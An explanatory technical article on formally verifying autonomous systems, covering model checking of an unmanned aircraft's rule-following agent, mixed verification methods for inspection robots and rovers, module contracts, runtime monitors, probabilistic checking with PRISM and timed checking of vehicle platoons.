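The 2014 study used a fuller agent in a virtual aircraft called VEC123. The agent decided when to move between flight phases, such as taxiing, cruise and approach. It repeatedly polled seven subsystems for information about air traffic control, nearby aircraft, the environment, fuel, position, routes and the vehicle's condition. Because the agent chose when to receive information, the subsystems could not overwhelm it. Polling also reduced the number of states to check. The route planner worked out where to fly, and the flight control system moved the aircraft.

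The team wrote 23 numbered properties for this agent. Eight of them (1–7 and 22) came from the Rules of the Air. The team derived the other fifteen, which represented airmanship, from interviews with experts.

| Number | Requirement | What AJPF checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Turn right when head-on; take all possible measures to avoid a collision; do not fly dangerously close | If the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in the avoidance phase |
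| 4 | Do not taxi without permission | The agent believes it is taxiing, lining up or taking off only if it believes it has the matching clearance |
| 5 | Keep 500 feet from people, vessels, vehicles and structures | After a 500-foot alert in flight, the agent eventually enters the avoidance phase |
| 6 | Keep 1,000 feet above nearby obstacles in built-up areas | The agent responds in the same way to a 1,000-foot alert |
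| 7 | Do not leave for certain aerodromes if the weather there is poor and radio contact is impossible | If the agent believes these conditions hold, it stays at the ramp for ever |
| 8–14 | Pay attention to air traffic control, intruders, surroundings, fuel, position, route and the aircraft's condition | The agent keeps polling the matching subsystem (for intruders, only during cruise and avoidance) |
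| 15 | Keep trying to complete the mission | Eventually the agent holds this goal until it believes the mission is complete |
| 16 | Stop trying once the mission is complete | The agent eventually drops the goal and the intention for good |
| 17–19 | Check the fuel before taxiing, cruise and approach | The agent starts each phase only if it has a belief about the fuel level |
| 20–21 | Change any route that a closure of airspace affects | After a closure notice, the agent eventually diverts; the stronger version checks each message in the exchange with the planner |
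| 22 | Keep 500 feet away, using the physical model | The agent never believes that the separation is unsafe |
| 23 | Do not keep old fuel readings | The agent eventually deletes every belief about a fuel level |

Some of these formulas are much weaker than their English versions. Properties 17 to 19 require the agent to have a belief about its fuel level but set no minimum, so an agent that believed its tank was empty could start its cruise without violating them. Properties 8 to 14 count polling as attention, so an agent could satisfy them by polling repeatedly and ignoring the answers. Properties 20 and 21 are better in this respect because they require the agent to act on one kind of answer.

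Property 7 is stricter than the law. The regulation forbids departure if forecasts indicate poor visibility or low cloud on arrival. The formula has "always" in its conclusion, so fog at the destination grounds the aircraft for the rest of the run, even if it clears an hour later. This error is on the safe side, but the formula would make a poor operating rule. The legal thresholds of 10 kilometres of visibility and a 1,500-foot cloud ceiling are built into two beliefs that the agent receives from elsewhere, so they don't appear in the formula.

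One formula covers the first three requirements. The second is to take "all possible measures" against a collision, and the team argues that the formula covers it because the agent has only one measure available, entering the avoidance phase. This makes the legal duty depend on the design. Less would have to be proved about an agent with fewer abilities, although a regulator might reasonably ask why the designers hadn't given it more abilities.

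### A fault that simulated flights missed

The team had already flown the virtual aircraft in the simulator when they checked the agent against these properties. Most held, but some did not. Webster and colleagues describe one failure in detail, which concerned property 23:

□(B fuel(level, L, N) ⇒ ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))

Here L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the message that reported it. AJPF found a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. In the failing state, the aircraft was at the ramp and the agent still had a fuel reading of 200 litres.

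The agent's other beliefs suggested that the mission was over, so the team first examined the plans for approach and landing. These deleted their fuel reading correctly. The team then searched the rest of the program and found that the agent received a fuel reading at three points in a flight but deleted it at only two. The missing deletion was near the start, when the agent was preparing to taxi. They added it to the relevant plan and ran the check again:

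| Version | New states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 28 | 5 min 41 s | Property violated |
| After the repair | 365 | 1 h 58 min 46 s | No errors |

The first search was short because AJPF stopped at the violation. Even so, 365 states is few for a check that took nearly two hours. Each new state took about 20 seconds on average and, according to the log, more than four million program instructions. As in the satellite study, the running time could not be judged well from the number of states.

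With both an old and a current fuel reading in its belief base, the agent might use the old one and approve a route that needs more fuel than the aircraft has. The team never saw this in simulation because the aircraft always carried enough fuel for each scenario. They could have found the fault by starting a simulated flight with a nearly empty tank, but they would have needed a reason to try it.

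This is stronger evidence for the method than the mistake the team planted in 2011, since they didn't know the fault was there. But model checking found it only after somebody thought of requiring the agent to delete its readings. The formula also allows the agent to keep an old reading for a while after a new one arrives, so it doesn't fully rule out the dangerous overlap. Requiring that the agent never hold two fuel readings at once would address the hazard more directly.

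### Three readings of one rule

By 2014, the team had written the head-on rule in three ways. Two aircraft might each believe that another aircraft is approaching. One turns left because the approaching aircraft is turning left, while the second holds its course for a minute before acting.

| Version | What the formula requires | Does the left turn pass? | Does the delay pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
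| 2011, first agent | Direction is right whenever an object is approaching | No | No |
| 2011, extended agent | Direction depends on the other aircraft's intention | Yes | No |
| 2014 | The agent eventually enters the avoidance phase | Yes | Yes |

The 2014 formula doesn't include turning right. The team assumed the planner would choose a route to the right, so the proof doesn't cover that part of the rule. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an agent that responded too late to avoid a collision would still satisfy the formula.

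A lawyer could defend more than one of these readings. The regulation requires both aircraft to turn right but doesn't specify how quickly, and the duty to avoid collisions may justify an exception. Phrases such as "approximately head-on" and "danger of collision" also need interpretation, and the 2014 team left that to the sensors. Another rule requires pilots to leave the landing area as soon as possible after landing. Webster and colleagues note that "always" and "eventually" do not capture this well, and suggest a logic with time limits.

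Despite these difficulties, the rules can be written in logic. Webster and colleagues cite a 2012 master's thesis in which Liu formalised sixty of them. But each formula expresses one interpretation of its rule, and a proof cannot show that a regulator would choose the same one. The team accepted that their properties would need to be validated against the required standards of behaviour. The 2014 paper lists each rule beside its formula and assumptions, which at least gives a regulator something specific to dispute.

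### How much of a pilot's licence does this cover?

Webster and colleagues compared their proofs with the part of a pilot's training that teaches the right decisions, which a pilot must learn to make to earn a licence. The comparison fits the Rules of the Air best, because pilots must know and apply them. AJPF can show that an agent applies a formalised rule under every combination of inputs in its environment, which is more thorough than any test an examiner could give a person.

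Pilot examiners can rely on a sample of questions and a limited number of manoeuvres because a person who passes will usually have many other abilities that nobody tested, such as noticing smoke in the cabin. A proof covers every case of the listed requirements, but it gives no reason to expect sensible behaviour outside them.

Nobody has to teach a pilot to stop pursuing a mission after completing it, or to disregard the old fuel reading when a new one arrives. The team had to state both as airmanship requirements, and the agent failed the second. They remarked that even facts that seem too obvious to mention to a human commander cannot be assumed to be obvious to an autonomous system.

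The proofs cover other parts of a pilot's competence only in reduced form. They represent keeping a lookout as polling a sensor, which the team assumed to be accurate in the 2014 checks. The flight control system handles the aircraft and needs separate evidence. Judgement is limited to specific exceptions the programmers anticipated, such as the left turn. Property 15 requires the agent to keep its goal until it believes the mission is complete, although a good pilot must sometimes abandon a flight. Webster and colleagues acknowledged that this was strict and that it might be better to let the agent give up.

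Costello and Xu (2020), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, examined the choice of a suitable landing site, which depends heavily on judgement. They observed that safety clearances for unmanned aircraft still required a qualified operator who could make decisions and bear ultimate responsibility for safe operation. There was no clear way to certify a vehicle to make decisions reserved for pilots. Verifying the 23 properties would not show whether a field is fit to land in, and a proof cannot make an agent answerable for the choice.

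Under international guidance, a remote pilot was essential for flights near other civil aircraft, and Webster and colleagues assumed in their 2014 study that one could take control at any point. On that assumption, the agent needs only some of a pilot's abilities for most of the flight. If the radio link fails, however, it has to manage alone until contact returns, including in situations that none of the 23 properties describe.

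## How is an inspection robot verified when its parts need different methods?

The checks on the unmanned aircraft relied on its sensors, route planner and flight control system working correctly. Teams working on inspection robots have tried to check such parts as well, using a different method for each.

Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, define inspection robots as those that go somewhere and look, without handling objects or touching people. They had worked in three British research hubs, for nuclear sites, offshore structures and space. Sending a robot to such places makes the work safer but often less efficient, because remote control is difficult. At the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor, one two-armed manipulator needs five operators. A robot that makes more of its own decisions can recover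 some of the lost efficiency, but it needs stronger verification.

### Which method suits which part?

One example is a wheeled robot that visits numbered waypoints in a nuclear waste store and measures the radiation at each. The table lists a reasonable verification method for each part of its software.

| Part | What it does | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds obstacles in camera images | Testing on large sets of images | Nobody can write down exactly what an obstacle looks like |
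| Localisation | Estimates the robot's position | Physical tests, and monitoring during use | The error depends on real sensors and real floors |
| Planning | Works out a route | Deductive proof | "No route crosses an obstacle" is easy to state and should hold on a map of any size |
| Decision agent | Chooses the next waypoint or retreats | Program model checking | The choices are discrete and their reasons explicit |
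| Motion control | Drives the wheels | Control theory and simulation | Speeds and positions vary continuously |
| Messages between parts | Carry commands and results | Model checking of a communication model | Faults depend on the order of events |

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) offers five recipes, collected from published studies, for formally verifying particular parts or aspects of an autonomous system. It recommends explicit, rule-based programs for high-level decisions, and learned components only for jobs that are hard to express as rules, such as recognising objects. The robot's design should stop a learned component's mistakes from spreading to the rest of the system.

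Informal methods are still useful alongside formal ones. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a crude simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test.

### Four methods on a simulated Curiosity rover

Controllers on Earth make most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover, although a message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to reach Mars. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated Curiosity a Gwendolen agent to make these decisions instead. The simulation used the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages.

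The rover tours three waypoints, A, B and C. It should skip a waypoint while the radiation there is high, and it should not open its arm or mast in strong wind. The team assumed that the battery would last.

They checked the agent with AJPF. One of the properties was

□(A_rover move_to_waypoint(A) ⇒ ◇B_rover at(A))

so if the rover sets off for A, it eventually believes it has arrived. B and C needed their own copies of the property. Unless the agent adds the belief by itself, this property can hold only if the verification environment reports an arrival after every move. A real rover can get stuck in sand.

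The team used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, to verify how the agent responds to sensor readings. They modelled the agent's decisions and proved that it selects no actions until the wheels, arm and mast are all ready. They also proved that the model classifies conditions as "Fine" if wind and radiation are both below 5, and that the rover is never at B while the radiation there is too high. The last result relies on the radiation at B decaying over time, as it does in the model. If the level rose while a real rover was already at B, the rover would break the rule whatever it decided next. The Dafny model is also separate from the Gwendolen program, so its proofs apply to the agent only if the two make the same choices.

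Each command to the wheels, arm or mast goes from the agent to a client node, which forwards it to a server node that carries it out. AJPF can check only agent programs, so the team modelled this exchange in CSP, a notation for communicating processes. Using the model checker FDR4, they confirmed that each command starts on the correct server and that the client eventually receives a result.

The nodes themselves were written in C++ or Python. The team considered formal verification of that code infeasible, so it used runtime verification, in which a monitor compares the system's actual behaviour with a formal property. Its tool, ROSMonitoring, places monitors between nodes so that selected messages must pass through them. One monitor checked that wind and radiation readings were positive and that the rover treated low values of both as "Fine", as assumed in the Dafny proof.

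Suppose the agent now sends the rover to B. AJPF covers the decision, FDR4 the delivery of the command, Dafny the interpretation of the readings and ROSMonitoring one of the assumptions behind it. But Cardoso and colleagues did not prove that these results fit together and left that for future work.

### From structured English to an assurance case

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues tried to connect such results through an assurance case. Their rover existed only as a design in Simulink, a tool for modelling systems as block diagrams. It was meant to explore a square indoor grid, visit the hottest points first, avoid obstacles and recharge when necessary.

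The team's safety expert identified 25 hazards and derived three main requirements. The rover must not run out of battery (R1), must not hit an obstacle (R2) and must visit every heat point it can reach (R3). The team then split these into requirements for individual components.

They wrote all 28 requirements in FRETISH, the restricted English of NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). A FRETISH sentence has up to six fields. Here is one about the component that chooses the rover's next goal, the goal reasoning agent (GRA):

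| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | None, so the requirement applies throughout |
| Condition | if recharge |
| Component | GRA |
| Shall | shall |
| Timing | immediately |
| Response | satisfy goal = chargePosition |

FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic:

H((recharge ∧ (Y ¬recharge ∨ first step)) ⇒ goal = chargePosition)

H means "at every step so far" and Y means "at the previous step". The formula therefore applies only when the recharge flag changes from off to on, or is on at the very first step. If the flag stays on for three steps, the GRA could choose the charger at the first and a heat point at the second without violating the requirement. The word "whenever" in the original English suggests a stronger requirement, that the GRA choose the charger at every step while the flag is set. An engineer could write this as "GRA shall always satisfy if recharge then goal =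 chargePosition". The rover's GRA does keep the charger as its goal while the flag is on, so the weaker requirement caused no problem here.

FRET gives an explanation, a diagram and a simulation of each sentence, which Bourbouh and colleagues found essential for getting the meaning right. Seven requirements needed "for all", which FRET did not support, so the team put placeholders in those sentences and filled them in after translation.

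CoCoSim then converted the Simulink model and its requirements into input for the model checker Kind2, which tested whether the component requirements together imply each main requirement. The design turns the recharge flag on if the battery's charge will not cover the trip to the next goal and then to the charger. If crossing each grid cell uses one unit of charge, a goal 6 cells from the rover and 5 from the charger needs 11 units, so a rover with 10 goes to the charger first. It can get there because it kept enough in reserve on its previous trip, provided the battery drains as predicted.

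Kind2 proved R1 quickly, but R3 was much harder. The times below come from the paper and from a poster by Bourbouh and colleagues:

| Grid | R1 (battery) | R3 (heat points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.487 s | Minutes |
| 4 × 4 | 2.395 s | 9.08 hours |
| 5 × 5 | 4.298 s | No result after two days |

The poster also gives 0.487 seconds for R3 on the smallest grid. This is probably a copying mistake, because it matches the figure for R1 and the paper reports "minutes" for R3. R3 is harder because it involves a loop between two components and conditions on every cell of the grid.

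For the planner, the team switched to Event-B, a method based on proof instead of state exploration. They proved

∀p, x · (p ∈ PlanSet ∧ x ∈ p) ⇒ x ∉ Obs

which means that no cell x on any plan p contains an obstacle. This holds for grids of every size. The drawback is that the Event-B model describes a generic planner, so the proof reaches the rover's own planner only if the two agree.

The team could not prove R2, the ban on collisions, for the whole rover because they had no model of its vision system. A plan that avoids every known obstacle can still lead the rover into one that the camera missed.

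The team put all these results into an assurance case built with AdvoCATE, a tool that links hazards, requirements and evidence. The argument for R1 included a successful run of Kind2, but the team also had to argue that the FRETISH sentence captured the English requirement, that CoCoSim and its translations were trustworthy, and that the different tools' descriptions of the rover agreed. People checked the first of these three points by reading, and did the same for the last where no automatic check existed. AdvoCATE imported some results automatically, and the team typed in the others. The team describes much of this work as ad hoc.

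Later work tries to reduce the manual effort. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) derives the formal evidence from the claims in the assurance case, for robots modelled in a notation called RoboChart.

### Contracts between modules

Contracts offer a more formal way of joining results. A module's contract has an assumption A about its inputs and a guarantee G about its outputs. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, write it as A ⇒ ◇G, because a module takes some time to produce its output. If module 1 feeds module 2, their rule for a chain is:

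| Statement | What establishes it |
|---|---|
| A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁ | Verification of module 1 |
| G₁ ⇒ A₂ | A comparison of the two contracts |
| A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂ | Verification of module 2 |
| A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂ | Conclusion |

It is easy to forget the second line when different teams build the modules. Suppose a localisation module feeds a navigation module, which stops the robot once the estimated position is within 25 cm of the waypoint:

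| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | The sensors work | The estimate is within 40 cm of the true position |
| Navigation | The estimate is within 20 cm of the true position | The robot stops within 45 cm of the waypoint |

G₁ does not imply A₂, because an error of 30 cm satisfies the first guarantee but breaks the second assumption. So even if both modules meet their contracts, we can't conclude anything about where the robot stops. It could be as far as 65 cm from the waypoint, the 25 cm tolerance plus a 40 cm error.

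To fix the mismatch between localisation and navigation, engineers can either improve localisation until its error is at most 20 cm, or relax the navigation requirements to allow a 40 cm error and guarantee only that the robot gets within 65 cm of its target. If they choose the second option, they must also check that the radiation detector still gives a useful reading from 65 cm away.

Luckcuck and colleagues have similar rules for a module that feeds several others and for a module that combines several inputs. The rule for combined inputs assumes that each output persists, so that all the inputs are available together. The engineer therefore has to handle timing separately. For example, an old radiation reading may still be available when the robot reaches a new waypoint, and applying the rule will not reveal that the reading is out of date.

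The team also tried the rules on Bourbouh and colleagues' rover and could show that it recharges fully when necessary, but not that it never runs out of battery. The 2021 study started with the requirement and used Kind2 to check whether the component contracts implied it. The newer rules instead derive a result from the contracts, so someone still has to compare that result with what the robot is supposed to do.

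### Four contracts in a nuclear store

The main case study in the 2026 paper is a simulated Jackal, a small rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. Luckcuck and colleagues simplified its ROS program to four modules and chose a method for each:

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | None | It reports exactly one estimated position | Code review |
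| Navigation | There is exactly one estimated position | It reports arrival exactly when the estimate matches the commanded destination | 47 simulated runs |
| Radiation sensor | The reading is not negative | On an "inspect" command, it marks the waypoint as inspected and reports green (below 120), orange (120 to below 250) or red | Proof by hand |
| Agent | The status is green, orange or red | It inspects each new waypoint, moves on if the status is green, and otherwise returns to the entrance | AJPF |

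The agent combines inputs from navigation and the radiation sensor, so the team had to show that the guarantees of those two modules imply the agent's assumption. This was easy because the status variable can only be one of the three colours. They concluded that the agent's guarantee eventually holds if there is a single estimated position and the reading is not negative.

The contracts match, but the one for localisation is weak. It requires the module to report one position but does not require that position to be correct, so a module that always reported the entrance would satisfy it. The team relied on code review for this module because their simulator has no sensor noise, so a simulated test would have been uninformative. They accept that a regulator might want tests on a physical robot.

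For navigation, they sent the rover to random places and measured how far from the target it stopped. The average was 21.4 cm, the best run 8 cm and the worst 43 cm. They had set a tolerance of 25 cm and concluded that the module met its contract, although the worst run exceeded that tolerance. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 4 mm, which is impossible with these figures. Over 47 runs, the best and worst alone would make it at least 3.7 cm, so 4 mm is probably a mistake for 4 cm.

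To check the agent, the team translated its contract into AJPF's property language by hand. They replaced coordinates with waypoint numbers and split each statement about all waypoints into a series of separate properties. One translation was too weak because the agent's "inspect" action does not name a waypoint. An agent that skipped waypoint 4 could still satisfy the property for waypoint 4 by inspecting waypoint 5. The team added a second version based on the agent's record of what it had inspected.

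The contract itself contains a mistake in its third guarantee, which is supposed to send the rover back if the radiation is dangerous or no waypoints remain. The printed formula amounts to this:

For every number i, if the status is red or orange, or there is no waypoint i + 1, the command is to move to the entrance.

Nothing connects i with the rover's current waypoint. There is no waypoint 13, so the condition is true for i = 12 wherever the rover is, and the formula always requires the rover to return to the entrance. Another guarantee requires it to inspect any new waypoint it reaches, so no agent could satisfy both. The AJPF properties follow the English meaning instead, so the proof does concern the intended behaviour. People currently apply the rules by hand. The team plan to add an automatic theorem prover, which might also detect contradictions of this kind.

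AJPF also proved that if the agent believes the radiation is dangerous, it eventually believes it is going to the entrance. The agent adds this belief just before sending the move command. In the part of the program the paper prints, if the move fails, the agent only displays "Failure". The rover could therefore stay where the radiation is highest without violating the property.

A contract also lets engineers replace a module without repeating the work on the others. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second agent in Dafny from the same contract. The Gwendolen agent can control the robot directly, but engineers would first have to rewrite the Dafny version as a ROS node.

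### Monitoring what nobody proved

Code review and 47 simulated runs could miss many faults in localisation and navigation, so Luckcuck and colleagues monitor all four modules while the rover runs. Their tool, VANDA, translates each guarantee into a monitor for ROSMonitoring, which Cardoso and colleagues had used on the Curiosity rover.

One of the agent's monitors, for example, checks that whenever the status in a message is not green, the command is a move to the entrance. If the status is orange and the agent sends the rover to waypoint 8, the monitor publishes an error, and other nodes can react to it. The team had to add code that publishes some of the agent's beliefs, because a monitor can check only what it receives. Over 30 runs, monitors that reported violations without trying to prevent them added negligible time to the mission.

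A monitor covers only the current run and detects faults only after they occur. It also cannot check a quantity that nobody measures. The simulator provided the Jackal's true position, so the team could compare it with the target. In a real store, a monitor would need an independent measurement to detect an error in the position estimate.

VANDA doesn't monitor assumptions, because one module's assumption usually follows from another's guarantee and checking it again would waste time. But no module guarantees assumptions about the physical world. If a broken radiation detector returned −1, the agent would continue its tour, because the team's model of the sensor program treats every reading below 120 as green. No monitor would report a violation, since the sensor's guarantee covers only readings of zero or more. A monitor for the assumption would catch the fault immediately. The Curiosity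 rover had one that checked that readings were positive, and Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding such monitors to VANDA.

### How common are mixed methods?

Most published studies still use a single formal method. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) found 181 relevant papers from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 runtime verification and 18 theorem proving. Thirty-one papers, or 17 per cent, combined different formal methods. In an earlier survey covering 2007 to 2018, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues put that share at 13 per cent.

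Model checking was the most common method in both surveys. Use of runtime verification grew substantially from 2013, and the newer survey also reports more use of probabilistic methods and of formal synthesis, which generates a plan or controller from a specification. Another 31 papers, some of which may also combine methods, deal with robots that have a learned component. The yearly count of these papers has been rising since 2018 but has never exceeded six.

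The rise from 13 to 17 per cent is weak evidence of a trend. Azaiez and colleagues used broader search terms and more sources than the earlier survey, and they warn that the results are not straightforward to compare. Their searches also named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which may have inflated the figures for those three. But the 17 per cent counts only combinations of formal methods, so it excludes studies that pair one formal method with testing or simulation.

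Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed 56 verification studies from the earlier survey and judged that their contract-based approach would suit 20 of them. Another 20 concerned swarms and other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which its rules cannot yet handle.

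## How are probabilities and deadlines brought into the proof?

A contract of the form A ⇒ ◇G requires a module to deliver its output eventually, if its inputs are as assumed. It sets no deadline and gives no probability that the assumption will hold. The properties that AJPF checks also lack deadlines and probabilities.

Suppose a robot must stop when a person steps in front of it. It satisfies □(B person ⇒ ◇B stopped) whether it stops after half a second or an hour. Engineers need a version with a time limit, such as □(person ⇒ ◇≤0.5 stopped), where ◇≤0.5 means "within half a second". AJPF cannot check this formula because it follows the order of an agent's steps, not how long they take.

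A yes-or-no proof doesn't show engineers how often a robot will fail if its sensor is right 98 per cent of the time. AJPF explores wrong percepts however rare they are, while a proof that assumes a correct sensor leaves them out.

### Ten steps at 98 per cent

A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely a property is to hold. The simplest kind of model it checks is a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Engineers can ask for P=?[◇done], the probability that the system ever reaches a state labelled "done". They can also require P≥0.95[◇≤100 done], which means that the probability of reaching such a state within 100 steps must be at least 0.95.

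Suppose a robot must complete ten steps, and in each one it must sense correctly and then act correctly. Sensing and acting each succeed with probability 0.98, independently of everything else. One step then succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, and all ten succeed with probability 0.9604¹⁰, or about 0.67, so the robot fails on about one mission in three.

Letting the robot try each step twice raises the chance of completing all ten steps to 0.984, because a step then fails only when both attempts fail, which has probability 0.0396², or about 0.0016. But the robot has to notice that an attempt has failed. If it can detect a failed action but not a false reading, it can retry only the action, and the chance of completing all ten steps is 0.81.

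Retries also take time. If each attempt takes ten seconds and the robot must finish within 110 seconds, it has time for only one retry in the whole mission. Its chance of finishing is then 0.93.

These figures all depend on independence. Suppose that the sensor doesn't fail at random, but that in 2 per cent of missions dust covers the lens throughout and every reading is wrong. Each reading still has a 0.98 chance of being right, but looking again through a dusty lens doesn't help:

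| Attempts allowed per step | Mission success, independent failures | Mission success, dusty lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.668 | 0.801 |
| 2 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 0.9994 | 0.980 |

With three attempts, the independent model predicts about one failed mission in 1,600. With the dusty lens, the robot fails one mission in 50. A model checker can calculate both figures correctly, but engineers have to know which model fits their robot.

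### From an agent program to PRISM

AJPF can find the states for a probabilistic model, but it doesn't account for how likely each branch is. *Two-stage agent program verification* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2018) extends AJPF to export its state graph to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. In one example, a robot hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only when the person is ready, which it judges from cues such as gaze and hand position. Engineers would like to know the probability that it drops the leg.

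The export works as follows:

1. AJPF lists the simple statements in the property, such as "the robot believes the person is ready".
2. It explores the agent program as usual, numbering each state and recording which of the statements are true there.
3. It skips its own check of the property, which could otherwise leave out parts of the graph.
4. It writes the states, transitions and truth values in PRISM's input language, and PRISM does the calculation.

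The transitions also need probabilities. The agent's plans don't determine these, so they have to come from knowledge of the sensors, motors and people involved.

One objection is that PRISM checks an exported graph instead of the program. Dennis and colleagues reply that AJPF's own property checker already works on an automatically generated graph, so the export changes little. They add that established checkers offer more assurance than AJPF that the checking algorithm is correct. However, there is little evidence about larger programs. *Model Checking of vGOAL* points out that the largest case in the published comparison had only 408 states, while one of the satellite checks had 16,609.

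### An agent that queries its own model

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* avoids AJPF's slow exploration by translating an agent program directly into a PRISM model. Its agent, LISA, is simpler than a Gwendolen agent. LISA treats goals as beliefs and handles all its current events in the same reasoning cycle, so the model doesn't have to track waiting events. The model has one variable for each belief, and one for each plan to record the step that plan has reached.

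If every plan has a different triggering condition, the agent never has to choose between plans and the model is a Markov chain. If some plans share a condition, the model is a Markov decision process, which also contains choices with no assigned probabilities. PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities over all the ways of making those choices.

The paper's example is a boat that searches an area for mines, strip by strip. If it has missed some spots, it can go back immediately or at the end of the mission. The programmer writes the probabilities of events such as rough seas into the agent program. The paper gives these results for completing the mission within 100 steps:

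| Model | States | Time to build | Time to check | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38.1 s | 2.1 s | 0.6389 |
| Markov decision process | 270,268 | 38.1 s | 1.9 s | At least 0.6357 |

The limit of 100 is in model steps, not seconds, and each reasoning cycle takes two steps, one to update the beliefs and one to advance the plans. The probability depends on the operators as well as on the quality of the agent's decisions, because the model gives the operators a 0.4 chance of aborting when rough seas make the boat ask for instructions. The operators therefore probably called off some of the unfinished missions.

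Once PRISM has built the model, a query takes only about two seconds, so the paper proposes that the boat also use the model during the mission. The boat would start the model from its current beliefs, calculate the chance of success for each applicable plan, and choose the best. The published figures are for checks before the mission, so they don't show how much better the boat's choices would be. Using one model for both purposes is also risky, because if its probability of rough seas is wrong, the boat may choose a bad plan and a check before the mission will contain the same error.

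### A searching aircraft

*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) models a small unmanned aircraft that looks for objects in an arena and carries them to a drop site. The aircraft returns to base when its battery is low and makes an emergency landing if it has a serious fault. It gives each available action a weight and chooses the one with the highest. The team modelled these decisions directly in PRISM, so the results do not apply to the code of an agent program.

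With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had 116,191,709 states. PRISM built it in 488 seconds and took between 298 and 813 seconds to check each property. Simulating 10,000 missions took more than two weeks.

| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and deposits every object in time | 0.6787 | 0.7610 |
| Searches the arena but misses an object | 0.1808 | 0.2617 |
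| Makes an emergency landing | 0.0552 | 0.0628 |

The team also calculated the probability of success by each of several deadlines, which cannot be learned by checking only whether success "eventually" happens.

The ranges in the table come from rounding. The model counts time in whole seconds, so it allows a 4.3-second action to take either 4 or 5 seconds, and PRISM finds the best and worst results. The ranges do not account for errors in the fault rates. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) gives the PRISM model's chance of an actuator failure as 0.00018 per second. If the real rate were twice as high, the probability of an emergency landing would be about 0.11 or 0.12, well outside the published range.

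Ireland and colleagues also ran a detailed simulation 2,000 times, with two objects, and report that its results agree with PRISM's bounds. This suggests that simplifying the model did little harm. But the data for the PRISM model came from smaller versions of the same simulation, which takes the fault rates as inputs, so the agreement is not evidence that those rates are right. The paper gives two success rates for the simulated missions, "almost 80%" in the text and 0.8750 in a table. Chance variation over 2,000 runs is only about 1.5 percentage points either way, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.

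### Joining a platoon in time

Deadlines in seconds require a model with clocks, such as a timed automaton. This is a finite-state machine whose transitions can depend on clocks and reset them. Its states can also limit how long the machine stays in them. To model a lane change that takes 15 to 25 seconds, the automaton resets a clock when it enters the lane-changing state, can leave that state once the clock reaches 15, and must leave by 25.

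*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) combined timed automata with AJPF. In a platoon, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. When a vehicle requests to join in the middle, the leader instructs the vehicle behind that position to open a gap, then gives the joining vehicle permission. Its driver changes lane by hand, and then the automatic speed and steering controls take over.

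AJPF checked the Gwendolen agent in a following vehicle and showed, for example, that the agent never starts the lane change if it never believes it has permission. This verification took around 12 hours, and checking the whole platoon this way was infeasible. Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, checked a leader and three followers in less than three seconds.

The team joined the two results like this:

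1. Split the requirement into φₐ, about each agent's beliefs and actions, and φₜ, about timing.
2. Use AJPF to check φₐ on the agent program in an environment without clocks. Removing the clocks only adds possible behaviour, because "a message arrives within three seconds" becomes "a message eventually arrives". If φₐ holds for every delay, it holds for the real ones.
3. Use Uppaal to check φₜ on the whole platoon, with a simple automaton in place of each agent program.
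4. Conclude that the real system satisfies both φₐ and φₜ.

Step 3 assumes that the agent's reasoning takes negligible time and that the automaton sends and receives the same messages as the program. The team built the automata by hand, wrote formulas describing their behaviour without the clocks, and checked those formulas on the agent code. This is good evidence that the automata match the program, but it could miss program behaviour that the formulas don't cover. Kamali and colleagues hoped to generate the automata from AJPF's exploration instead.

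The split also excludes requirements that put a deadline on a belief, such as "within five seconds, the agent believes it has started". The cruise-control car from an earlier section similarly had to brake within its reaction time once it stopped believing the distance was safe. Engineers could restate such a rule in terms of the percept, which a timed automaton can represent.

Uppaal verified that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50. These ranges don't match the times printed for the separate actions:

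| Action | Printed time | Needed for joining | Needed for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gap | 5–15 s | Yes | Yes |
| Change lane | 15–25 s | Yes | Yes |
| Approach the vehicle in front | 5–15 s | Yes | No |
| Restore the gap | 5–15 s | Yes | No |
| Total | | 30–70 s | 20–40 s |

Both verified ranges are consistent with a time of 15 to 25 seconds for opening or restoring a gap, so the printed 5 to 15 seconds is probably an error. The paper attributes the action times to an engineers' study, and the verified limits depend on those times being accurate.

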